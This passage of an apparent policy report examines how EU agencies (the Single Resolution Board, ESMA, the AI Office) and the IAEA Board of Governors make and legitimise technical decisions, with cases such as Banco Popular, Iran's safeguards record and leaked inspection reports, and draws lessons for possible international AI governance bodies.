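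The judgment loosened the doctrine more than its wording suggests. ESMA still has to predict whether a market will become unstable and decide how much harm to traders is too much. Since 2014 an agency may make such judgements as long as the law specifies when it may act, what it must consider and what it may do. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* found the decision disappointing because it was brief and did not fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments.

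### The sale of Banco Popular

When the court ruled on short selling, the EU was designing a system for dealing with failing banks, and *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) examined what the ruling meant for it. The resulting law created the Single Resolution Board, an agency in Brussels that takes over when the ECB's supervision has not kept a large bank healthy. "Resolution" means selling or restructuring the bank outside ordinary insolvency and making its owners and some of its lenders bear the losses. Because such a decision affects public budgets and private property, the legislators involved the Commission and the EU Council to satisfy *Meroni*. The law sets out a very fast procedure:

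1. The Board must find that the bank is failing or likely to fail, that no alternative would save it, and that resolution is in the public interest.
2. It adopts a resolution scheme and sends it to the Commission immediately.
3. Within 12 hours, the Commission may ask the EU Council to object that resolution is not in the public interest, or to approve or reject a material change in the money the scheme takes from a common fund.
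4. Within 24 hours, the Commission must endorse the scheme or object to its other discretionary aspects.
5. After an objection, the Board has eight hours to change the scheme accordingly. If the Council finds no public interest in resolution, the bank goes into national insolvency proceedings instead.

The Board first used this procedure on Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank whose depositors were withdrawing their money. The ECB declared on 6 June 2017 that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Board prepared the scheme overnight and adopted it on 7 June. The scheme reduced the value of the bank's shares to zero and turned some of its riskier debt (Tier 2 instruments) into new shares, which Banco Santander bought for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme within hours.

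On 1 June 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed five actions that investors had brought against the resolution scheme, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). In one of them, two foundations had sued only the Board. The General Court held that they were entitled to challenge the scheme but rejected their arguments against it. Although the foundations had lost, the Commission appealed against the finding that they were entitled to sue. On 18 June 2024, seven years after the sale, the Court of Justice ruled in the Commission's favour. It held that the scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so the foundations should have sued the Commission instead of the Board.

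### Is the endorsement control or form?

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the ruling, the arrangement satisfies *Meroni* because the law limits the Board's wide discretion over whether and how to resolve a bank. It sets objective criteria and gives the Commission or the EU Council the final assessment of the discretionary aspects. The High Authority had kept only a right to refuse, whereas the Commission's objections oblige the Board to change the scheme. The Commission also sends an observer to the Board's meetings, who may join the debate and see all the documents, so its officials can already be familiar with the case when the scheme arrives. Because the Commission must defend the decision in court, it has a reason to check it.

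But the court had to describe the Commission's role as real. If the Board's scheme had been binding by itself, an agency would have held the discretion that *Meroni* forbids, and the whole system would have been in doubt. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what the law requires than of what Commission officials did in the early hours of 7 June. Their endorsement decision expressed "agreement" with the scheme and with the Board's reasons for thinking resolution necessary in the public interest. An objection would have sent the scheme back for up to eight hours while the bank was running out of cash, so the Commission had a strong reason not to object.

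The Commission endorsed the next well-known scheme just as quickly. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the ECB found on 27 February 2022 that Sberbank's Croatian subsidiary was failing or likely to fail. The Board's scheme and the Commission's endorsement both date from 1 March, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025). The observer may have settled any disagreements beforehand, so quick approval doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the scheme. But if that is what happened, the real control takes place in closed meetings, and neither Parliament nor investors can tell how much control is exercised.

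The same judgment shows that having a body to sue does not guarantee a hearing. The 2024 ruling prevented Sberbank from challenging the Board's scheme. Sberbank could not challenge the endorsement either, because it owned the Croatian bank through an Austrian company and the court held that only its economic interests had suffered, not its legal rights. Popular's former shareholders did get a hearing on a separate question, whether they would have been better off in ordinary insolvency proceedings. They lost in November 2023, when judges rejected their claims that Deloitte's valuation was biased and that the EU had denied them a fair hearing (Euronews, 2023).

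### The dispute over the doctrine

On medicines, food safety and chemicals, EU agencies advise and the Commission formally decides. Chamon argued in 2010 that the agency generally makes the decision in practice, because the Commission lacks the expertise to assess the advice properly. He called the Commission's part a "rubberstamp". Other agencies, such as the one for aviation safety, take binding decisions in their own name, and he thought that in those cases the law matched what happened in practice.

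He also thought that lawyers had misread the 1958 judgment, which concerned private bodies to which the High Authority had given its own powers. EU agencies are public, and most of their powers used to belong to national authorities, so the Commission has not transferred its responsibility to them. He thought the court was originally concerned with preserving companies' legal protection, and Patrin's archival research supports this.

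Chamon suspected that the Commission favoured a strict reading because it feared that agencies would become rivals. Its president, Romano Prodi, warned Parliament in 2000 that new agencies could create conflicting centres of power. National governments often prefer an agency to a stronger Commission, because they have representatives on the agency's board and can compete to host its headquarters.

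Defenders of the doctrine can borrow Majone's argument that experts should not decide who gains and who loses. In its 2024 ruling the Court of Justice held that the forbidden discretion concerns the fundamental issues of a policy area, where somebody has to reconcile conflicting aims. In a bank's resolution these aims include protecting financial stability, national budgets and the rights of shareholders and creditors. The Commission is at least politically answerable for such choices. Parliament elects its president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot dismiss the Board. Dismissing the Commission would be a crude sanction for one bad endorsement, but the power to do so gives Parliament leverage over the institution that makes the endorsement.

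The defence depends on the Commission really making the choice, and the 2024 ruling raises a doubt about that. The General Court had tried to separate the discretionary parts of a scheme, for which the Commission would answer, from the technical parts, for which the Board would. The Court of Justice held that the two are "inextricably linked", which was a good reason to make the Commission answer for the whole scheme. But if the judgement about the public interest cannot be separated from the valuation and the choice of tools, a body that cannot check the technical work cannot really make the political choice.

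### Why the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind the main chatbots. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the companies that provide them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require the company to reduce risks, and restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a department that the Commission set up by its own decision in January 2024, does this work. The Office has no legal personality, so its decisions are the Commission's, and a company that objects must sue the Commission.

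In June 2023 Parliament voted for an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with legal personality, though mainly to coordinate and advise national authorities. The final Act does not cite *Meroni* as a reason for choosing the Commission instead, but the doctrine provides a strong one. To decide whether a model poses a "systemic risk" to the EU, and whether a company has done enough about it, officials must weigh uncertain dangers against the value of the product. An agency with that power would need either detailed criteria, which go out of date quickly in AI, or the Commission's endorsement of each important decision. The choice was also practical, because the Commission could start with its existing staff, while a new agency needs a headquarters, a board and a budget, and governments may argue over each of them.

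*Meroni* probably did not rule out an agency, since the short-selling judgment shows that the court will accept considerable agency powers if enough conditions are attached. But placing the AI Office inside the Commission means that the officials who evaluate a model work for the institution that decides. It also makes the office less independent. Its head has no protected term and needs no approval from Parliament, and its staff take instructions from an institution that is also trying to build a successful European AI industry. A commissioner could hold back an enforcement case for trade or industrial reasons, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove.

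### Current proposals to widen agencies' powers

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to give ESMA direct supervision of important market infrastructure, such as the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. Legislators have since argued about how many firms ESMA should supervise and who should control it. The lower houses of the Czech and Italian parliaments objected that the plan gives ESMA work that belongs at national level, according to Mondaq's *Examining The June 2026 Rapporteur Reports On MISP* (2026).

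In June 2026, two members of the European Parliament published draft reports that went further than the Commission in some respects. The drafts would put all clearing houses and the EU's 32 securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, under ESMA. They would also give the Commission a vote on ESMA's board of national supervisors and let an appeal board suspend ESMA's enforcement measures while a firm contests them.

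Finance ministers took a narrower position on 9 October 2026. Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) reported that ESMA would replace national supervisors only for the largest and most significant firms, an approach modelled on the ECB's banking supervision. According to Bentzien's *EU-Finanzminister unterstützen erweiterte Rolle für Esma*, a full-time executive board with a chair and five independent members would make decisions about these firms. The board of national supervisors would keep control of regulation, strategy and the budget.

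One disputed clause would have let nine national supervisors demand further consideration of the executive board's drafts of individual decisions, according to UA.News' *Most EU finance ministers back ESMA oversight compromise*, which relays a report by Politico. France objected, and the ministers agreed on wording that limits such delays and lets ESMA act in emergencies. The Commission still complained that ESMA would lack the autonomy it needs. Parliament had not yet adopted its position when the ministers made their deal, so the final law may differ.

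*Meroni* has little bearing on the main struggle over ESMA, which is between its full-time leadership and the national officials on its board. The doctrine protects the Commission's and the Council's policy choices against an agency. The national officials have the expertise to check a draft, but some of them also have an interest in protecting an exchange in their own country.

### Approval without scrutiny

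A ban on delegating discretion does not give the political institution the knowledge to exercise that discretion. Legislators can comply by requiring the institution to sign off on work that experts have already finished, and a shorter deadline leaves it less time to check that work. The agency can then say that the Commission decided, and the Commission can say that it relied on the agency, an excuse the court rejected when the High Authority tried it in the 1950s. After Banco Popular, the law again makes one institution answerable in court, which helps investors, but it cannot ensure that anyone there examined the scheme.

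Governments that set up an AGI authority would be tempted to do something similar, with its secretariat evaluating a model and a council of ministers approving the order to shut it down. When there are weeks to decide, the council could have its own technical staff join the evaluation and publish its reasons for accepting one risk rather than another. If the authority must act overnight, it would be more honest to let the secretariat decide, under conditions like those for ESMA's short-selling bans. The secretariat's order would expire after a fixed time unless the council renewed it after having time to read the evidence.

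## Who votes at the International Atomic Energy Agency

When IAEA inspectors report that a country has broken the rules, the agency's Board of Governors judges the report. Its members have time to read it, because the Board usually meets every quarter and can spend years on one country. But only 35 of roughly 180 member states sit on the Board, and its most powerful members do not have to accept the full inspections that they vote on.

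### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA Statute, the treaty that created the agency in 1957, divides its work among the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the secretariat. Each member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference elects most of the Board, approves the budget or sends it back, and confirms the Board's choice of director general. On most other matters it can only discuss and recommend. The Board runs the agency. It appoints the director general for four years and controls his work. He heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, and no single government may give him or his staff instructions.

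The agency's inspections and accounting, called safeguards, check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If inspectors suspect a breach, the procedure is as follows:

1. The inspectors report to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether the state is in "non-compliance". A simple majority of those voting is enough, and nobody has a veto.
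3. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach, and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not comply, the Board can stop the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights, but only if the Board recommends it.
5. The Security Council can impose sanctions. Its five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, can each veto them.

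The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The standard inspection agreement says only that the Board "may" report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. In practice, the Board has used its judgement about both whether to find non-compliance and when to report it. The standard agreement also sends most disputes to arbitration but excludes disputes over such a finding, whereas a bank can ask judges to review the ECB's reasons.

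### How a state gets a seat

The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members. It must choose the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, the Board must also choose the most advanced state in that region. Designated members serve for a year, and the Board can designate them again any number of times. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two years, mostly by regional quota, and they cannot stand for the next term.

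The Statute does not define "most advanced", so the sitting Board members decide who qualifies. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, reports that a group of experts began work on criteria in 1995 and largely agreed on which factors should count, but not on how to weight them. The same countries return year after year, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany, Japan, Canada and India. In 1969 an American delegate already counted 11 "de facto permanent members".

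When the Statute was being drafted in 1956, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Belgium, whose uranium came from its colony in the Congo, answered that there would be no agency without the producers, who therefore had a right to seats.

Election by all members did not guarantee fairness either. Under an informal understanding from the 1956 talks, Africa and the Middle East were to get two elected seats, but in 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt and rejected Morocco. In 1961 it approved two more seats for the Board by acclamation, partly to help the region. At the same session, it again failed to elect an African country. South Africa's apartheid government held the region's designated seat. As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend its meetings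 without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership".

### The enlargement that has not taken effect

Amending the Statute looks much easier than changing the ECB's mandate, but it can still take decades. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states. It then binds all members, although a state that objects may leave the agency. An amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, which the General Conference approved on 1 October 1999, is still not in force 27 years later.

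By 2025, 68 states had accepted the amendment, and 120 needed to. Only eight of the 68 had done so since 2017, and at that rate reaching 120 would take another half-century. The IAEA's legal office notes that the number required rises as states join the agency. It was 96 in 2007.

The amendment's second condition may be harder to meet. The Board must adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight regions, and the General Conference must confirm it with 90% of the votes. Arab governments had said in 1998 that they would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. The 90% threshold, which Slovenia proposed the next year, in effect gave them the protection they wanted. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some told him that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

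Without a list, the regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state that belongs to none cannot stand for election. Twelve members still belong to no group. Kazakhstan, one of the world's largest uranium producers, spent about 30 years trying to join one. Before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat anyway, and the negotiations that followed led to its admission to the Far East group.

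The amendment would also do less for equality than its supporters hope. Five of the eight new seats would be designated, raising the designated share of the Board from 37% to 42%. The amendment would fix how many designated members must come from each region, but the Board would still choose them. Since 2015 Iran has attacked the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the technologically advanced states. The United States replied that the 1999 amendment was the right way to change the Board, which is a weak answer while the amendment is stalled.

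In 1988 a working group considered sharing out seats by six measures: the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capacity, uranium production and financial contribution. It concluded that looking for a single right measure was futile. Dahl had made the same point about votes in international organisations generally. At the IAEA, the lack of an agreed measure has helped the states that already have seats.

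### Five recognised weapon states and everyone else

The agency's most important work now comes from another agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, the same five that have a veto in the Security Council. These five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, without a deadline. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the agency check all their nuclear material. The five have voluntary agreements under which inspectors may visit civil plants that each government lists, and a government can remove a plant from its list.

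India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm this. A state can belong to the agency without joining the treaty, and Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists India and Pakistan among the Board's members for 2025–26. Both countries can therefore vote on whether others have complied with a treaty they refused to sign.

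India's position became still more unusual in 2008. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, barred most nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty unless they opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. India wanted to buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons programme. The IAEA's Board approved, without a vote, an inspection agreement for the civil plants that India chose to declare, and the suppliers then exempted India from their rule. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before. But India kept its nuclear weapons and still gained the access to nuclear trade that other countries had given up such weapons to get.

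### Iran and South Korea

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to low levels for power stations or to about 90% for bombs. Inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. In November 2003 the Board deplored this but did not formally find non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had persuaded it to suspend enrichment.

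The talks broke down in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The resolution relied on breaches already described in the 2003 report, nearly two years earlier, but the diplomacy had changed since then. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment that July and imposed sanctions in December.

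India voted against Iran both times while it was negotiating its nuclear deal with the United States. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi publicly warned that the deal would die in Congress if India did not support the next resolution. India may have had its own reasons for voting as it did, but the warning made it hard to present the Board's decision as purely technical.

South Korea's case came between the two stages of Iran's. In August 2004 the South Korean government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77%. The agency also learned of a plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. In November 2004 the Board's chairman expressed serious concern on the members' behalf, but noted that the quantities were small and nothing suggested the work had continued. The Board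 did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

Iran had a far larger programme, concealed it for longer and obstructed inspectors, whereas South Korea cooperated after its disclosure. These differences justified a milder response to South Korea, but they do not show that it had complied. The Board could have recorded the breach without punishing the country, as it had done in March 2004, when it reported Libya to the Security Council for information only and praised it for admitting and giving up a secret weapons programme. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, later criticised the Board for not making a formal finding against South Korea. Iranian diplomats have often cited the case as proof that an American ally gets gentler treatment.

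### The dispute over the state-level concept

The Board also has to decide how much freedom to give the inspectors. For decades they mainly followed fixed criteria, which set how often they visited each plant based on the type and amount of nuclear material there. The method was predictable and treated similar plants alike. But it concentrated inspections in countries with large civil industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, and it was poor at finding secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large weapons programme partly alongside the sites they visited.

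The secretariat gradually moved to what it calls the state-level concept. Its staff consider a country as a whole, work out the plausible ways it could obtain material for a weapon, and concentrate on the important steps in each. They use inspections, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments.

In 2012 Russia objected that the secretariat was widening its own powers without the Board's approval. Russia feared that the staff's impressions of a country would replace measurement, and that intelligence from a few Western governments would shape those impressions. Iran, Argentina and Brazil, among others, had similar worries. The General Conference asked the director general, Yukiya Amano, for an explanation. His 2013 report did not satisfy the critics, so he wrote a longer one in 2014. He assured them that the state-level concept created no new rights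 or duties for states or the agency, and that the staff would use objective factors and check outside information. In September 2014 the Board took note of the report, neither approving nor rejecting the concept, and the secretariat continued to use it.

Russia had a political interest in limiting the influence of Western intelligence. It was not protecting its own plants, since inspectors visit them only by agreement. Countries subject to the new method had a more direct reason for concern. The objection was still reasonable, because a fixed rule lets governments see in advance what inspectors will do, though it also helps a government that cheats plan around them. The dispute gave the Board two years of written explanations and a set of promises by which it can judge the staff, which is more than the European Parliament got from the ECB in most of its exchanges over banking supervision.

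### The case for unequal seats

Defenders of the Board argue first that a vote of all members could block enforcement. The accused state and its allies can vote in the General Conference. About 120 countries, including Iran, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which often defends its members against Western pressure. If most of them voted together, they could stop any finding. The General Conference also meets only once a year, too rarely to deal with missing nuclear material. These are good reasons to have a small Board, but not to let the previous Board choose 13 of its members.

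The second defence is a more general form of Belgium's 1956 argument. The agency needs the money, laboratories and experts of the most advanced countries, and those countries might ignore a body that could outvote them. This was a serious concern in the 1950s. A more ambitious plan of 1946, for an Atomic Development Authority that would own the most dangerous nuclear plants, had already failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. Getting both into one organisation probably required giving them permanent influence. But the five are also exempt from inspection, which is a separate privilege.

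Defenders also point to the size of the membership. About 190 states belong to the treaty, and nearly all of them joined knowing that it had two classes of members. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. This is real consent, and wider than any the ECB can claim. But many governments had to join in order to buy nuclear technology, and they expected the five to disarm. When the five kept their weapons and India obtained its exemption, the bargain became worse than the one those governments had accepted. They can leave the treaty on three months' notice, but a country that leaves invites suspicion that it wants a bomb.

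### Iran since June 2025

Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Security Council suspended sanctions against it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It had also failed since 2019 to give the agency credible answers about uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*.

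On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined ten days after the vote. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The Board held two further important votes on Iran in 2026.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
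|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

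The Board votes behind closed doors, and the tallies for 2026 come from diplomats. One member could not vote on either occasion that year because it owed the agency too much money. 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН* reported this for the September vote. Under the Statute, a state that is two years behind on its contributions loses its vote.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed both resolutions of 2026. Russia and China opposed them, joined only by Niger, whose military government has drawn closer to Russia. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states therefore led both sides. On the day of the June vote, the United States launched new air strikes on Iran in a war that had begun in February.

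In 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran, and the Security Council could act. This time they objected that the decision had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can each veto its resolutions. The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, but Iran, Russia and China do not recognise them.

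In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, appealed to the Security Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). On 13 November he reported to the Board that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. His report proposed gradual steps towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

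Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that on 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that Grossi told the Board inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the past quarter. Grossi has said that no technical obstacle prevents access to the damaged sites. Iran's ambassador told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the attacks.

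### When exempt states judge the evidence

Nobody disputes Grossi's central finding that inspectors have not seen the bombed sites or the enriched uranium since June 2025. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, instead criticizes the governments that vote. In a letter to the Board's governments, described in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, he asked whether the agency was again giving political cover to an attack on his country. The timing in 2025 does not prove that the resolution caused the attack. But a state outside the treaty bombed sites that the agency was inspecting, and a state exempt from full inspection joined in, then sponsored the resolutions that condemned Iran for keeping inspectors out.

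Iran would probably have resisted any finding, since it hid nuclear work long before anyone bombed it. The weapon states also cast only three of the 23 votes in September. But the Board's composition gives Iran an argument it can make without accounting for the missing uranium, and gives undecided governments a respectable reason to abstain. Inspectors can do sound work and still lose authority when the states that decide what their findings mean are exempt from the same rules or allied with a state that is.

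A similar division could arise in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national regulation, an agreement that denies advanced chips to countries without certified rules, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies train the most capable models. If the agency's board reserved seats for the states most advanced in AI, the states building the most capable models would judge whether the others comply. The founders could require every state that votes on compliance to accept the same inspections, including at its military laboratories. They could also have the technical staff publish findings of breach under agreed criteria, and leave the board to decide only the response. The inspection requirement might keep the United States or China out. The founders would then have to choose between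 treating members equally and including the countries the agency most needs to inspect.

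## Secret nuclear inspection findings and public scrutiny

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told governments that it could not rule out a diversion of Iran's nuclear material. News agencies quoted the report the same day, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) warned readers that the full text was not public and that they should distinguish the quoted passages from what the agency had published in September. Citizens whose governments vote on Iran therefore learn about the evidence through leaks. The agency's founding treaty and its agreements with states oblige it to keep secrets.

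### What the agency must keep secret

Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars the director general and his staff from disclosing any industrial secret or other confidential information that they learn through their work. IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency, cited this rule in an earlier dispute. Staff regulations extend the duty beyond the end of their employment.

The standard safeguards agreement, in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, restricts the agency as a whole. Paragraph 5 forbids it to publish what it learns through inspections or to pass it to any state, organisation or person. It allows two exceptions:

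- The agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require.
- The Board may decide to publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places and information, likewise requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules for staff and a procedure for breaches. According to a letter from Iran that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), the committee that drafted the model protocol in the 1990s assumed that the Board would adopt new secrecy rules before or together with it, and the Board endorsed them in March 1997. Governments thus accepted more intrusive inspections on condition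 that the results stayed confidential.

### How one finding travelled

In early 2019 inspectors visited a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, that Iran had not declared as a nuclear site. Israel's prime minister had named it in a UN speech a few months earlier. The inspectors' findings passed through five stages, losing some information at each.

1. **Inspectors** wiped surfaces with small cloths, which pick up microscopic particles. They knew the exact place, and what their hosts had told them about it.
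2. **Laboratories** analysed the samples under code numbers, so the analysts did not know which country they came from. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna and uses a network of others in member states. In 2018 the median environmental sample took 143 days from collection to evaluation, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).
3. **The secretariat** compared the results with Iran's declarations and asked Iran to explain them. Its staff write an internal evaluation of each country, which even Board members do not receive.
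4. **The Board** heard about the problem at a special meeting on 7 November 2019, which the American ambassador called unprecedented in the U.S. government's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2019). A written report soon afterwards mentioned man-made uranium particles at an undeclared location but did not name the place.
5. **The public** had already heard of the uranium traces that September, from diplomats who spoke to reporters anonymously.

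The agency's annual statement told the public much less. It sorts countries into groups and gives one conclusion for each group. In the statement for 2018, one group contained 59 states where the agency had found no sign that declared material had been diverted and was still checking for undeclared material. Iran belonged to this group because it was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, and the Turquzabad samples did not change its group. The accompanying background text had a short section on Iran, but the statement itself did not distinguish Iran from countries whose evaluations were merely unfinished.

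The Board requested a comprehensive assessment in November 2024 and received a fuller account on 31 May 2025. The agency found that Iran had carried out secret nuclear activities with undeclared material at three locations, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), which drew on a Reuters story. Reuters had seen the confidential text.

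### The annual report and its published part

The statement opens the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the director general sends to the Board each year. He asks the Board to release only the statement and a background summary. Together they took up 21 of the more than 90 pages in the report for 2018.

| Subject | Released part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | One for each group of states | An account of how the agency carried out safeguards in each group |
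| Inspections and material | Mostly totals | Figures for individual states |
| Problems | A short summary | A longer account, including weak national accounting systems |
| Money | A short summary | The estimated cost of safeguards in each state |

Outsiders can make this comparison because someone leaked the full report. *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, a post on the legal scholar's website Arms Control Law, published the next year's edition and thanked a friend "acting in the interest of transparency".

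The restricted version has also become less informative about the inspectors' own work. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, compared three editions. In 2000 the agency reported how often it had met its inspection goals, which set how much material inspectors must check and how quickly they must be able to notice a loss. It had fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor, and partly met it at 7%. It also analysed each failure without naming the country. In 2010 it gave only the number of facilities where it had met its objectives, and in 2015 it gave no results, only counts of facilities, inspections and days worked.

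Missing an inspection goal does not mean that nuclear material has disappeared, and the secretariat's shift to the state-level concept had required it to change its method. But Heinonen pointed out that minimum goals still applied to each facility and state, so the figures still existed. Without access to them, governments that pay for inspections can see how many took place but not whether they were enough.

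### Iran and the leaks

Iran complained as early as 2005 that Western media regularly obtained the director general's reports before Board meetings. In its 2021 letter it blamed the distribution system, a website called GovAtom, where more than 1,000 people from all the member states could read the reports and so could leak them.

The leak of 27 February 2026 involved unusually sensitive information. *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, said the agency had confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in satellite images. The war between the United States and Iran began the next day. The leak probably told Iran's enemies little, since diplomats had already identified the tunnels to reporters. But it shows how badly the secrecy rules protect the location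 of dangerous material, which is the information that most needs protecting. The full report is now public.

After a confidential inspection report leaks and before it is officially released, the people who have the text decide what others learn about it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) described "an egregious failure by Iran" and an elaborate cover-up. The institute, a research group in Washington, has long experience with such documents, and its judgement may be fair. But readers who had only the analysis could not tell which of its strong words came from the inspectors. Iran's diplomats, who also had the text, could dispute the institute's reading but had no more reason than the institute to give the public a balanced one.

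The reports have also varied in detail. In 2016 Heinonen complained in The Tower, an advocacy outlet, that the agency's report on Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal left out the size of the country's uranium stockpile, which the deal limited to 300 kilograms. By 2025, under the same secrecy rules, the agency was reporting the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram.

### The Parchin arrangement

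The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The agency had been asking to visit the suspected building since early 2012, and satellite images had shown demolition and earth-moving there. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, the agency and Iran signed a plan for settling questions about past weapons research. The plan mentioned a "separate arrangement" for Parchin that neither side published.

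A US law passed that spring required the president to give Congress the deal and all related agreements. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo learned of the Parchin arrangement from agency officials in Vienna and demanded the text. The Obama administration said it had no copy, because the arrangement was between the agency and Iran, and offered closed briefings on the contents. Yukiya Amano, then director general, met senators in Washington on 5 August and declined to show them the text. He said he had a legal duty to protect it, as he would protect confidential information about the United States.

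Two weeks later the Associated Press published what it said was a draft of the arrangement, under which Iranians would take the samples at Parchin themselves. Amano objected that such reports misrepresented the arrangement, which he called technically sound, but he could not release it. In September he told Iranian legislators that the agency would not disclose confidential information, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*. Iranian technicians then took the samples without inspectors present, and the agency said it had confirmed that the samples were authentic.

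Congress's deadline to reject the nuclear deal had passed a few days earlier. That December the agency reported that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose, and that Iran's changes to the building had seriously weakened the agency's ability to check. The Board closed the file the same month.

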